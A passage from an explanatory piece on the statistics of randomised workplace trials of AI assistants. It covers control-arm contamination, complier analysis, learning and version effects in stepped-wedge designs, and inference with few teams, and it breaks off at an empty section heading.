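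All this takes many more teams. With eight teams at each level instead of 12, the variance of the estimated total effect is 1.5 times as large, and the firm would need 36 teams to match the precision of a simple two-arm trial. Spillover is even harder to detect. An effect of 4 takes about 20 times as many teams to detect as an effect of 18, because (18/4)² is about 20. Also, only half the members of each half-equipped team provide data on spillover. A software vendor with thousands of client teams might manage this, but a firm with 24 teams should choose the comparison it most needs.

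The Honduran trial's simplifying assumptions are also doubtful in an office. Giving an AI licence to the person who reviews everyone's reports could matter far more than giving one to a new recruit. If each team has one reviewer, the firm could randomise the reviewers separately and give AI to half of them.

Help can also spread between teams, for example through a shared folder of templates. Malaria researchers face a similar problem when mosquitoes cross between treated and untreated villages, and they sometimes leave a buffer zone between the arms. *Analysis of contamination in cluster randomized trials of malaria interventions* suggests that statistical adjustment could make these zones unnecessary, and argues that the spread is worth measuring because it provides information about indirect effects. A firm that records which teams share documents could at least check whether control teams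 with close links to AI teams improve more than other control teams.

### Safeguards for the control arm

The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested several ways to keep control participants away from AI, including restricted laptops, separate schedules, monitoring, incentives and an "amnesty" survey after the trial. The paper doesn't test how well these work. In medicine, Magill and colleagues found many trials that used such safeguards, but hardly any that measured contamination carefully enough to judge whether the safeguards worked.

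Blocking AI websites on work devices and networks is cheap and stops casual use. It can't stop someone from using a phone, and it gets harder as ordinary software adds AI features. In a laboratory, staff can collect phones at the door, but this is impractical in an office for three months.

Keeping the arms apart is more common in medicine, where 13 of the trials in Magill and colleagues' review held treatment sessions at different times or places. This suits workshops with strangers better than teams that work near each other. Researchers must also avoid giving each arm its own time of day, as the Gap experiment did. Running several sessions for each arm in random order would keep people apart without tying either arm to a time of day.

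Usage logs show who opened the company's assistant, but they miss AI use through private accounts. Screen recordings, which METR used to check compliance in early 2025, catch more, but recording everyone's screen for months is expensive and intrusive.

An amnesty survey asks people after the trial whether they broke the rules, and guarantees that they won't lose pay for admitting it. It will probably still undercount violations, since some people forget and others won't believe the guarantee. The survey should ask how often people used AI and for what, because one question to a chatbot in eight weeks is very different from daily use.

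Some interviewees would exclude the data of people who broke the rules. This can bias the comparison, as can dropping people who ignore the tool. If struggling control participants turn to AI and the researchers remove them, the remaining control group is unusually capable and AI looks less useful than it is.

Trials can try to make participants less inclined to use a treatment they weren't assigned. Two trials in Magill and colleagues' review promised the control group the treatment at the end as an incentive, and a firm can do the same with delayed access. Eight told participants only about the treatment they were assigned. Procter & Gamble's experiment did something similar, but in an office where half the staff have a new tool, the other half would soon find out.

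A pilot can show whether these measures are enough before the firm commits to a design. *Promoting smoking cessation and preventing relapse to tobacco use* describes a feasibility study that randomised individual patients, with a plan to consider randomising whole wards in the main trial if the programme appeared to have influenced the smoking of more than 30% of the control group. *Set up and assessment of progression criteria for internal pilots* describes a trial of toothbrushing lessons and text messages that started by randomising year groups within schools and kept the option of switching to whole schools.

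### Estimating the effect on people who comply

Dividing the effect of access by the share of people who use the tool works only if nobody in the control arm uses AI. If some people do, and the researchers have measured it, they can divide by the difference in use between the arms instead. This estimates the effect on compliers, the people who use AI if assigned to it and don't use it otherwise. Suppose 80% of the AI arm and 20% of the control arm use AI, and output is 6% higher in the AI arm. The effect on compliers is

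6 / (0.8 − 0.2) = 10%

The division also widens the confidence interval. If the interval around the original 6% estimate runs from 2% to 10%, the interval around the corrected 10% estimate runs from about 3% to 17%. The correction estimates the effect for a particular group of people, but it doesn't recover the statistical power the trial lost.

Keogh-Brown, Bachmann and colleagues (2007), in *Contamination in trials of educational interventions*, compared methods of analysis using published and simulated data and found that complier analysis was less biased than either intention-to-treat analysis or an analysis restricted to people who followed the trial protocol. Yet none of the trials that Magill and colleagues reviewed had used complier analysis to deal with contamination.

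The method assumes that nobody does the opposite of their assignment, that the assignment affects people's output only by changing whether they themselves use AI, and that using AI means the same thing in both arms. A workplace trial can easily violate the last two.

Spillover violates the second assumption. In the half-equipped teams above, everybody followed their assignment, so the difference in use is 100% and the complier effect is 6 / 1 = 6. The adjustment changes nothing, because it accounts only for who used AI, and Ben benefited without using it. *Causal Inference with Interference and Noncompliance in Two-Stage Randomized Experiments*, by Imai, Jiang and Malani, extends complier effects to spillover, but the method needs a two-stage design, which requires many teams.

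The third assumption fails if the control arm uses a weaker tool. Suppose the company's assistant raises output by 10% and a free chatbot raises it by 5%. With the same rates of use, the difference between the arms is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7%, and dividing by 0.6 gives 11.7%, which is higher than the assistant's true effect of 10%. Underreporting makes the estimate too low. If the true difference between the arms is 6% but only half of the AI users in the control arm admit to using it, the estimate is 6 / (0.8 − 0.1) = 8.6% instead of 10%.

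Even when the assumptions hold, the estimate leaves out the 20% who would use AI in either arm. They are probably the firm's most enthusiastic users and may gain more from it than anyone else.

### Strict control or ordinary work?

Paskov and colleagues describe a trade-off between control and realism. Short, tightly controlled studies keep the trial arms apart but don't resemble real work, while longer, more realistic ones are more exposed to contamination and spillover.

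For an employer deciding whether to buy AI licences, some of what looks like contamination belongs in the control arm. Suppose 30% of the firm's staff already use their own chatbots and will continue to if it doesn't buy licences. A trial that bans these chatbots compares the new assistant with a way of working the firm no longer has, and so makes the licences look more valuable than they are. The trial should allow staff to use their own chatbots in both arms.

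But if Ben borrows Amira's login, or starts using a chatbot only because she showed him how, the trial has caused the contamination, because it wouldn't have happened if the firm hadn't bought the tool. A sensible rule is to let control teams keep the tools they had before, to forbid shared licences, and to measure AI use in both arms before and during the trial.

Strict control matters more in trials of dangerous capabilities, because contamination makes a model look safer than it is. The four admitted cases of AI use in Active Site's control arm were about 5% of that arm. Even if all four got the full benefit of AI, the measured effect would be about 95% of the true one. Undetected use would have to be far more common to explain the trial's unclear result.

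Strictly banning AI can also drive people away, as METR found when developers refused to work without it. If a ban removes 20% contamination but the people who gain most from AI refuse to take part, the firm has probably made its estimate worse. The firm can correct, at least roughly, for contamination it has measured, but it has no data on people who never joined the trial.

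## Learning effects and tools that change during the trial

Researchers also disagree about when to measure AI's effect. A team may slow down while it learns a new tool and speed up later, so a trial can estimate the effect on first use, the effect after practice or an average over some period. Suppose AI lowers a team's output by 5% in the first month, then raises it by 3% in the second and 8% in every later month. The average effect would be a 5% loss in a one-month trial, a 2% gain in a three-month trial and a 6.5% gain over a twelve-month licence.

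*Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2021) defines exposure time as the time since a team first received the intervention, and the effect curve as the effect at each exposure time. Researchers can estimate one point on the curve, its average over a stated period, or the long-term effect, which exists only if the curve levels off. Averages from two trials aren't directly comparable if they cover different lengths of time.

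A firm deciding whether to buy licences for a year needs the twelve-month average. A firm that has already been through the difficult first months and is deciding whether to renew will find the 8% more useful. A regulator worried about a novice who tries a model for one weekend needs the effect on first use.

A longer trial gives people more time to learn, but it also gives the vendor more time to change the tool.

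### Calendar, experience and version

A team's output can change because of the season, because the team has more experience with AI, or because the vendor has released a new version. In a parallel trial, all the AI teams start on the same day, so these three things change together. The control teams show how the season affects work without AI, but not whether a growing gap between the arms comes from learning or from an update.

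A staggered rollout can help. Suppose AI raises a team's output by 4% in its first month, each further month of experience adds 2 percentage points, and an update at the start of month 4 adds 3 points. The table shows AI's effect in the example firm's stepped-wedge trial.

| Group | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 6% | 11% |
| B | no AI | 4% | 9% |
| C | no AI | no AI | 7% |
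| D | no AI | no AI | no AI |

Group A's rise from 6% to 11% could come from learning, the update, or both. But in month 4, groups A and C use the same version, so the 4-point gap between them comes from group A's two extra months of experience. Group B in month 3 and group C in month 4 are both in their first month with AI, so the 3-point gap comes from the update.

This works only if experience has the same effect with either version. Each comparison also uses groups of six teams. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2025) say in *Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary* that statisticians don't yet understand well how models behave when effects vary with both calendar time and exposure time.

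*Fixed-Effects Models for Causal Inference in Longitudinal Cluster Randomized and Quasi-Experimental Trials* (2026) notes that a stepped-wedge trial can't identify a separate effect for its final period, when every team has the intervention. If month 5 is the final period, the trial therefore can't evaluate an update that arrives then.

### How learning can turn a gain into a loss

The standard stepped-wedge model assumes that AI has its full effect immediately and that this effect stays constant. If people learn to use the tool better during the trial, the estimated effect can be harmful even when the tool helps.

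The smallest possible version of the trial has two groups of teams and lasts three months. In this example, every team would finish 100 reports a month without AI, and AI raises a team's output by 2% in the first month of use and 8% in the second.

| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (AI from month 2) | 100 | 102 | 108 |
| B (AI from month 3) | 100 | 100 | 102 |

AI helps both groups in every month they have it. Yet a model with fixed effects for team and month estimates that AI lowers output by 1%. It gets there by averaging two comparisons:

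- Between months 1 and 2, group A gets AI and gains 2 reports. Group B is still waiting and gains none. The estimated effect is 2 − 0 = 2.
- Between months 2 and 3, group B gets AI and gains 2 reports. Group A already has AI, so the model treats its change as the ordinary trend. But group A gains 6 reports because it is learning. The estimated effect is 2 − 6 = −4.

The average is (2 − 4) / 2 = −1.

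To get the general formula, write δ₁ for the effect in a team's first month with AI and δ₂ for the effect in its second. The first comparison gives δ₁. In the second, group B gains δ₁ and group A gains δ₂ − δ₁, so the difference is 2δ₁ − δ₂. The average of the two comparisons is

1.5δ₁ − 0.5δ₂

The second month's effect has a negative weight because group A serves as a control when it already has the treatment. Any gains it makes from practice therefore lower the estimate of the AI's effect. The estimate is negative whenever the second month's effect is more than three times the first month's.

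Halkiewicz and Alexeev (2026) prove in *Adequacy radii for stepped-wedge trials with time-varying effects* that these weights don't depend on the number of teams in each group, so adding teams only makes the wrong estimate look more certain. Treating the differences between teams as random instead of fixed helps a little. If the correlation between a team's output in any two months is 0.7, the formula in Kenny and colleagues' paper gives weights of about 1.41 and −0.41, and the estimate is still −0.5%.

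The firm's five-month schedule has the same problem. A fixed-effects model gives a team's first four months with AI weights of 1.0, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2. If AI's effect is 2%, 4%, 6% and 8% in those months, the model estimates 1%, although the average effect is 5%. Halkiewicz and Alexeev show that when learning makes the effect grow in a straight line, this model always estimates the effect half a period after the start, however long the trial lasts.

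Kenny and colleagues found signs of the problem in real data. An Australian trial removed weekend health services from twelve hospital wards in random order. The standard model estimated that patients then stayed about 12% longer. When Kenny and colleagues let the effect vary with exposure time, the average effect rose to about 26%. They also reanalysed the Washington State trial of medicine for patients' sexual partners, where the odds ratio for infection went from 0.95, a slight benefit, to 1.17, a slight harm. This change shows how much an estimate can depend on an assumption about timing. It isn't evidence that the policy did harm, because both intervals included no effect.

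### Estimating the effect by exposure time

The most direct remedy is to estimate a separate effect for each month of exposure and then average them. In the two-group example, the first comparison gives δ₁ = 2. Between months 2 and 3, group A gains 4 more reports than group B. This difference equals δ₂ − 2δ₁, so δ₂ = 4 + 2 × 2 = 8. The average effect is then 5%, which is correct.

This analysis gives less precise estimates because calculating δ₂ involves doubling δ₁, which also doubles any error in δ₁. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2026), in *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials*, calculated that a trial switching to this analysis commonly needs a sample 1.5 to 3 times as large, and sometimes far larger, to keep a 90% chance of detecting an effect.

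The sample size needed depends heavily on which part of the effect curve the researchers want to estimate. In one design with six groups, estimating the average effect over all six periods of exposure required 1.7 times as many clusters as the standard analysis, but estimating the average over the first three required only 1.1 times as many. In a design with eight groups, estimating the effect in the first period of exposure required 6 people per cluster in each period, while estimating it in the sixth required 36. The later estimate needs more people because every group reaches its first period with the intervention, but only a few reach the sixth before the trial ends. Stepped-wedge trials are therefore a poor way to measure effects after long practice.

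Lengthening the follow-up barely helps if every team already has AI, because the extra months include no untreated teams. In earlier simulations by Kenny and colleagues, however, such months made the estimate of the long-term effect more precise if the effect had levelled off. Adding months before the rollout is more useful for estimating the average effect. In one six-group example, one extra month raised the chance of detecting the effect by roughly 8%, and three raised it by about 18%.

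A better option is to keep some teams without AI until the trial ends. Halkiewicz and Alexeev calculated the benefit for 24 clusters and five periods, the size of the firm's trial. They assumed a correlation of about two thirds between a cluster's results in any two periods. The last column converts their results into the number of teams needed to match the precision of the standard analysis with 24 teams.

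| Design | Variance compared with the standard analysis | Teams needed |
|---|---|---|
| All teams get AI, six at a time | 2.27 | 54 |
| Four teams wait until after the trial | 1.52 | 36 |
| Twelve start in month 2, twelve wait until after the trial | 1.46 | 35 |

Holding back just four teams removes most of the extra cost. The parallel trial in the last row also never uses teams as controls once they have AI, so even the simplest analysis gives the average effect over the follow-up.

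It is risky to run the standard analysis first and switch only if a test detects learning, because the test may miss it. For a tuberculosis trial with 18 health facilities, Halkiewicz and Alexeev calculated that a test for changing effects had only a 37% chance of detecting variation large enough to halve the coverage of the 95% confidence interval.

If the firm is confident that learning takes only a month, it can use a compromise that Kenny and colleagues recommend, which is to estimate a separate effect for the first month and assume a constant effect afterwards. This keeps the data from the difficult first month and is sometimes slightly more precise than discarding them.

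### Training, practice and reorganised work

*How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* suggests that simple technologies such as apps may have an immediate and lasting effect, while the effect of training can fade and surgical skills can improve with experience. An AI assistant is as easy to install as an app, but using it well is a skill that people can improve with practice. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might show little uplift, then succeed at the same task after six months of learning about AI.

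Anand (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with either a language model or traditional resources. Those with AI did better on average, but the gains were very uneven. Skill in getting useful answers from the model, filtering them and checking them predicted who gained most, while grades and prior knowledge did not. Anand recommends short training in these skills. This is plausible, but people who already have the skills may differ in other ways, so a course might not give everyone else the same benefit.

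Paskov and colleagues warn that differences in AI skill can confound a trial. Random assignment balances skill between the arms on average, so the main risk is a chance imbalance, which researchers can reduce by stratifying on experience. The participants' skill still limits whom the result applies to. For example, Becker and colleagues describe the developers in METR's early-2025 trial as having moderate AI experience.

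If everyone trains before assignment, as in Active Site's laboratory trial, the comparison estimates what access adds for trained people, without the effect of the training itself. The drawback in an office is that the control arm also learns to use tools they can open on their phones.

Researchers who want to measure AI's effect after teams have practiced with it can use a run-in period, in which the AI teams use the tool for a month or two before the main measurement starts. The control teams should have a run-in of the same length without the tool. Giving AI to every team for the run-in and then taking it away from half would be a mistake, because the control teams would have just lost a tool.

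Teams may take much longer to learn than individuals do. A team member can learn to write better prompts in a week, but the team may need months to find out which drafts no longer need a full review and to agree on who checks the rest. A run-in period that is long enough for the individual may therefore end before the team has changed how it works. Firms can roughly estimate how long the run-in should be by recording when teams drop meetings or reassign work. Someone who joins in month 3 will have less experience of working with AI than the rest of the team, so trials that measure the effect on the team should count time from when the team first got AI.

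### What people can do once the AI is gone

Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested whether practice with AI leaves people more capable without it in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*. Their experiment at the consulting firm BCG had a main sample of 573 consultants, although 986 took part at some stage and only 487 submitted work. Each consultant attempted two of three data-science tasks outside their usual skills, with 90 minutes for each. One arm had ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and 20 minutes of training in how to use it. The other had 20 minutes of training in how to use Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and other public resources.

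Consultants with ChatGPT scored higher than the control arm by 49 percentage points in coding, 20 in statistics and 17 in prediction, on a scale set by professional data scientists' scores. Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that these consultants did better than the control arm when they later answered technical questions without ChatGPT. They compare AI to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger only while they wear it.

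The trial compared two ways of practising and had no group that didn't practise. The control arm had spent up to three hours practising the same tasks with other resources, so both arms may have learned a similar amount. The trial also tested people after a few hours, so its result is weak evidence about the effects of a year of daily use.

Other experiments have found that some skill remains. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay with or without AI. Those who had AI scored higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among students who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), an experiment with 1,174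 adults, found a similar pattern. Heavy AI use was associated with much better performance on a later module without AI, but only among people who had also put sustained effort into the first task. Neither pattern proves that the way people used AI caused the difference, because more motivated people may both work harder and remember more. These results, along with the worse performance of students who had used the plain GPT-4 tutor, show that the lasting effect can be positive, negative or too small to detect.

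That makes carryover in a crossover trial hard to predict. If δ is the effect of AI and κ is the effect that remains after a team loses it, the trial's estimate is

δ − κ/2

If the true effect is 6 reports a month and lost practice makes κ equal to −2, the estimate will be 7. A washout period would fix this only if people regained their old skills during it.

The firm could estimate κ by checking whether teams that had AI first finished more reports over the whole trial than teams that had it second. But this compares different teams, so it loses the precision that makes a crossover attractive, and the firm can't reliably use it to check the assumption the design depends on. With a correlation of 0.7 between a team's output in the two periods, the standard error of κ would be almost five times that of the AI effect.

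Lost skill also affects ordinary control groups, because more and more people are used to working with AI. Suppose Ben finished 6 reports a month before he had AI and 7 with it, and after a year he can finish only 5 without it. His monthly output would fall by two reports if he lost AI, though it rose by only one when he got it. A trial that takes AI away from its control arm measures the two-report fall, which is relevant to a firm thinking of cancelling its licences but would overstate what AI has added since Ben first got it. The fall may also shrink as he gets back into practice.

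The developers who took part in METR's late-2025 trial may have been out of practice at working without AI. That would have raised the estimated speed-up and offset some of the bias from developers who refused to take part. Researchers could ask control participants how often they use AI and when they last worked without it, and report the results separately for people who are still in practice.

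### When the model changes during the trial

AI models can change without notice. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing many more requests after an update, and that the researchers could no longer use the earlier version. A change like this could easily look like people getting worse at using AI.

If an update reaches all the AI teams in a parallel trial on the same day, the comparison between the arms is still valid. Suppose AI adds 4% in each of the first two months and 10% in the third, after an update. The average of 6% is correct for that quarter, but neither version of the tool added 6%, so the report should also give the monthly effects and the date of the update.

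Updates can also reach the control arm if its members can keep using their own chatbots. Suppose the boost to team performance rises from 10% to 16% with the company's assistant, and from 2% to 8% with free chatbots. The gap stays at 8 points, so the trial would correctly show that the assistant's advantage over free chatbots hasn't changed, but this wouldn't be evidence that AI hadn't improved.

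Paskov and colleagues worry more about updates that reach only some participants, which they regard as a threat to internal validity. The comparison between the arms as assigned is still randomised and still estimates the effect of getting the product as the vendor delivers it. But comparisons between versions can be biased. If the vendor updates its heaviest users first, the new version will look better partly because heavy users have it.

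A firm that controls its own updates can randomise which teams get the new version first and treat that version as a second intervention. *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions* (2025) extends the analysis by exposure time to trials with more than one intervention. It also warns that assuming constant effects can bias the results, as it can with a single intervention.

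In an ordinary stepped-wedge trial, the right analysis depends on whether learning or updates matter more. Lee and colleagues show that the standard model works fairly well when effects vary only with calendar time. For the firm's schedule, their formula gives weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to the effects in months 2, 3 and 4, and no weight to month 5. If an update in month 4 raises the effect from 4% to 10%, the estimate is 5.8%, close to the true average of 6% for those three months. But a model that assumes the effect changes with learning can give an estimate with the wrong sign when the effect changes with calendar time instead, and vice versa.

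The data may not show which model is right. When Lee and colleagues reanalysed the Australian hospital trial, the average effect by calendar time was close to the standard estimate and well below the average by exposure time, and they couldn't tell which curve was correct. The 26% therefore depends on the assumption that the effect changed with exposure and not with the date. Lee and colleagues recommend deciding before the trial starts how the effect is likely to vary. With AI, it is likely to vary with both exposure and date, which is a good reason to keep some teams without AI throughout the trial.

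Freezing the model avoids the problem. Paskov and colleagues propose that vendors guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study and label every version clearly. A frozen model is the right choice for a trial that informs a decision about releasing that particular model. It suits an employer less well, because the product they are buying will keep changing. Staff may also abandon a frozen assistant for a newer one on their phones. If the firm tests the live product, it can send the assistant the same questions every week and save the answers, which would at least reveal large changes that the vendor didn't announce.

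### Are trials out of date when they appear?

Paskov and colleagues describe a conflict between speed and rigour. A careful study of long tasks can take years, and by the end both the model and the question may have changed. The published version of Procter & Gamble's experiment with GPT-4 came out about two years after the workshops. Its results, like those from BCG, are not a sound basis for predicting how much a current model would help.

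But some results of a trial go out of date more slowly than others. The number of people who finish a task without AI doesn't depend on the latest model. A review queue will still delay a team if newer models produce drafts even faster. The time teams take to reorganise their work probably changes more slowly than the models do, though a tool that needs less supervision could change that too.

If novices can do something dangerous with this year's model, they can probably do it with next year's, unless the safeguards improve. But a finding that they can't, such as Active Site's from mid-2025, may no longer hold after the next release.

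A result can also become outdated as users get better at working with AI, even if the model stays the same. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people confuse how well users perform with AI today and how well they would perform after a few more years of practice. A trial can better estimate that later performance by recruiting experienced users or training participants for weeks, and it should report their results separately from beginners' results.

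A firm's teams may never use one model long enough for its long-term effect to appear. If teams need three months to adapt and the vendor replaces the model every four months, the effect has hardly levelled off before they start adapting to the next model. The firm would do better to estimate the average effect of having the live product, including updates, over six months or a year. A parallel trial can do that if the control teams are willing to wait that long for access.

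## What can be concluded from few teams

The third dispute is whether a trial can show that AI caused a difference when a firm has only 24 teams and can't recruit 200 more. It can if the difference is large. Random assignment removes systematic bias however few teams take part, but ordinary differences between teams can easily hide a moderate effect, and common statistical methods understate the uncertainty.

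### Why adding teams helps more than adding people

A trial's minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that it has a given chance of detecting, usually 80%. For k teams of m people, split evenly between two arms, it is

(t₁ + t₂) × √(4[1 + (m − 1)ρ] / (km))

The result is in standard deviations of individual output. The square root is the standard error of the difference between the arms, and the part in square brackets is the design effect. The values t₁ and t₂ come from the t distribution, a bell curve with thicker tails than the normal distribution because the variation between teams is estimated from only k teams. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, they are 2.23 and 0.88 with 12 teams, and slightly smaller with 24.

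If ρ is 0.1, the formula gives these results.

| Teams in total | People per team | People in total | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 48 | 1.40 |
| 12 | 8 | 96 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 16 | 192 | 0.71 |
| 24 | 8 | 192 | 0.55 |

The last two trials both have 192 people, but the one with more teams can detect a smaller effect. Adding people to a team averages out differences between individuals, but not what they share, such as a good manager or a difficult client. Even with unlimited people in each team, 12 teams could not reliably detect an effect below 0.57, so they would still do slightly worse than 24 teams of eight.

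Suppose people in the example firm finish 7.5 reports a month on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The firm could reliably detect a gain as small as 1.1 reports per person, or 15%, with all 24 teams, but only about 22% or more with 12 teams. Either trial could easily miss a gain of 10%, which might be worth far more than the licences cost.

These standard deviations describe individuals. Averages for teams of eight vary less, so an effect of 0.55 individual standard deviations is about 1.2 standard deviations of team averages. Readers should check which kind a trial uses before comparing its effect with that of another trial, such as *Too Late to Prune*, which scored groups rather than individuals.

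The formula also assumes all teams are the same size. Martin, Hemming and Girling (2019) note in *The impact of varying cluster size in cross-sectional stepped-wedge cluster randomised trials* that unequal clusters often give less precise results. If the firm's teams averaged eight people with a standard deviation of four, the usual correction would raise the design effect from 1.7 to 1.9.

### Counting the possible assignments

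Randomisation inference tests for an effect without assuming that output is normally distributed or requiring a value for ρ. We first suppose that AI has no effect on any team. Each team's output would then have been the same in either arm, so we can calculate the difference between the arms for every assignment that the randomisation could have produced. The p-value is the share of those assignments that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

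Suppose a trial has six teams, three with AI and three without. The AI teams' monthly output changes by +7, +5 and +4 reports, and the control teams' by +3, +1 and −2. The average changes are 5.3 and 0.7, a difference of 4.7 after rounding. There are 20 ways to choose which three teams get AI. Only the real assignment and its exact reverse, which gives −4.7, produce a difference this large in either direction, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

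The p-value would still be 0.10 if each AI team had gained 700 reports, because the actual assignment of teams already gives the most extreme result of the 20 possible assignments. With three teams per arm, this test can never reach the usual 5% threshold.

| Teams per arm | Possible assignments | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |

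An ordinary t-test on the same six changes gives a p-value of about 0.05. This is lower because the t-test assumes that the changes follow a bell curve, and six numbers are too few to check that.

Researchers can also use randomisation inference to calculate a confidence interval. They subtract a supposed effect, say 2 reports, from each AI team's result and repeat the test. The interval contains every supposed effect that the test doesn't reject. This calculation assumes that AI has the same effect on every team.

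The same counting applies to a stepped-wedge trial. The hospital study that Hargreaves and colleagues criticised had four wards, which the investigators could have put in 24 orders, so even a randomised version could not have produced a p-value below 1/24, or about 0.04. The investigators calculated their sample size as if patients were independent, without accounting for the wards.

### Why common methods find effects that aren't there

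Most researchers analyse cluster trials with a mixed model, which estimates both the effect of AI and how much teams differ. With few teams, the estimate of how much teams differ is unreliable. With six teams in total, the measured variance between team averages within each arm has a 26% chance of being less than half the true variance. The chance is 11% with 12 teams and under 3% with 24. When the estimate is too low, the confidence interval for the effect of AI is too narrow. The estimate may even be zero, in which case the model treats 48 colleagues as 48 unrelated people.

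Some software makes this worse by comparing the result with a normal distribution, which assumes that the variation is known exactly. Robust standard errors are also too low with few teams, because they are based on how far each team's result lies from its arm's average, and each result pulls that average towards itself. With three teams per arm, they come out about 18% too low.

The table shows how often a test with an intended false-positive rate of 5% would find an effect when the AI has none. It assumes equal teams whose averages follow a bell curve.

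| Teams in total | Correct formula for the standard error, normal threshold | Uncorrected robust error, normal threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 18% |
| 12 | 8% | 10% |
| 24 | 6% | 7% |

*Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* (Kahan, Forbes and colleagues, 2016) found excess false positives in trials with medium as well as small numbers of clusters. Robust standard errors are typically too small with fewer than 40 clusters, according to earlier work cited in *Minimum number of clusters and comparison of analysis methods* (Barker, D'Este and colleagues, 2017).

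The simplest correction is to reduce each team to one number, as in the firm's parallel trial, and use a t distribution with two fewer degrees of freedom than there are teams. With teams of equal size in a simple two-arm trial, this loses little or nothing compared with a mixed model. Researchers who need a mixed model can use the Satterthwaite or Kenward–Roger correction, which bases the threshold on roughly how much independent information the teams provide. Kenward–Roger also enlarges the standard error. Corrected versions of robust standard errors scale up the distances from the average, and they also need a t distribution. A randomisation test is a useful check on any of these methods.

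None of these corrections makes a small trial more informative. They widen the interval to reflect how little the trial can show.

### The minimum for a stepped-wedge trial

Stepped-wedge trials often have few clusters. In an earlier review by Barker and colleagues, 45% of trials had fewer than ten. One reason may be that researchers believe the design needs fewer clusters than a parallel trial, which is true only in some conditions.

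Barker and colleagues used simulated trials to find out how few clusters are enough. Most of their simulations had three steps and 3, 6, 9, 18 or 36 clusters, with between 5 and 100 people measured per cluster in each period. The outcome was binary, and the intervention either had no effect or raised the outcome's frequency from 10% to 20%. They generated 2,000 datasets for each of 240 scenarios and analysed them with four common methods.

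With three clusters, no method both avoided bias and kept false positives at 5%. The mixed model had a false-positive rate of up to 8% and badly overestimated the effect when each cluster had ten people or fewer. Generalised estimating equations, which researchers often combine with robust errors, gave too many false positives with nine clusters or fewer. With three clusters of five people, they produced no result in about 13% of the simulated trials. Barker and colleagues recommend a mixed model and at least six clusters for a three-step trial, two at each step.

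A trial with enough clusters to avoid misleading results may still have too few to detect an effect. With ρ at 0.1 and no underlying trend, the mixed model detected the doubling in 89% of simulated trials with six clusters of 100 people, and in 65% with six clusters of 50. Teams at work are closer in size to the simulated clusters of ten. With clusters that small, 18 clusters gave less than 70% power, and it took 36 to reach 77%. A firm that measures the same people every month, on an outcome with more detail than yes or no, should have more power than these simulated trials.

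The minimum of six also depends on favourable conditions. The simulated clusters were equal in size, no data were missing, the trend was a straight line and the intervention took effect immediately. Barker and colleagues warn that estimating a separate effect for each period, as most real analyses do, may require more than six clusters. They also assumed that a cluster's results are as similar in distant periods as in neighbouring ones. If neighbouring periods are more alike, none of the four methods would keep false positives at 5%. Six is therefore a bare minimum, and a firm with only six teams should expect an uncertain answer.

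### Getting more from the same teams

The most useful addition is usually a baseline measurement. If a team's output before assignment has correlation r with its output afterwards, adjusting for the baseline in a regression multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by about 1 − r². With r = 0.7, the variance falls to about 51% of its original value, and the minimum detectable effect falls from 0.83 to about 0.6 with 12 teams and from 0.55 to about 0.4 with 24. The adjustment assumes a roughly linear relationship between earlier and later output. A reorganisation just before the trial could destroy that relationship and leave the baseline with little value.

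Measuring for longer also helps. If the correlation between a team's output in any two months is 0.7, using three months on each side of the assignment instead of one cuts the variance of each team's change in output from 0.6 to 0.2 times the monthly variance. This assumes that one month's bad luck doesn't continue into the next, which is doubtful if a team has lost a client. Extra months also change which effect the trial estimates.

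Matching similar teams in pairs before randomising makes unbalanced groups less likely, but it has two drawbacks in a small trial. Twelve teams form only six pairs, so the analysis has half as many degrees of freedom as it would without pairing. Matching therefore improves the chance of detecting an effect only if the outcomes of paired teams have a correlation above about 0.2. Pairing also reduces the number of possible assignments from 924 to 64 (two for each pair, across six pairs), which raises the smallest possible p-value from a randomisation test from 0.002 to 0.03.

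In constrained assignment, the firm lists all 924 ways to split 12 teams into two arms of six, discards those in which the arms differ too much in past output or type of client, and draws one of the rest at random. The method relies on these characteristics affecting the outcome. The randomisation test must count only the assignments that the firm would have accepted. If the firm keeps only the 92 best-balanced splits, the smallest possible p-value is 2/92, or about 0.02. The firm should also check that the restrictions don't always force two particular teams into the same arm.

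When one firm has too few teams, several firms can run the same trial and pool their results. With 12 teams of eight, each firm's estimate has a standard error of about 0.27 standard deviations. Averaging five such trials reduces the standard error to 0.12. Each firm should randomise its own teams, so that differences between firms don't affect the comparison.

The standard error of 0.12 applies to the average effect in those five firms. Conclusions about other firms also have to allow for variation in the effect between firms. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 across firms, the standard error of the average rises to 0.15, and the effect in a sixth firm could still be far from that average. Five firms are also too few to estimate this variation well.

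Pooling trials assumes that "finished report" and "without AI" mean much the same thing in each one. A shared protocol can set the outcome, AI version, comparison and trial length in advance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends that researchers publish each arm's average, standard deviation and size, and the intracluster correlation (ρ), so that others can combine trials later. Firms planning future trials could then use measured values of ρ.

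### A stricter threshold or an interval?

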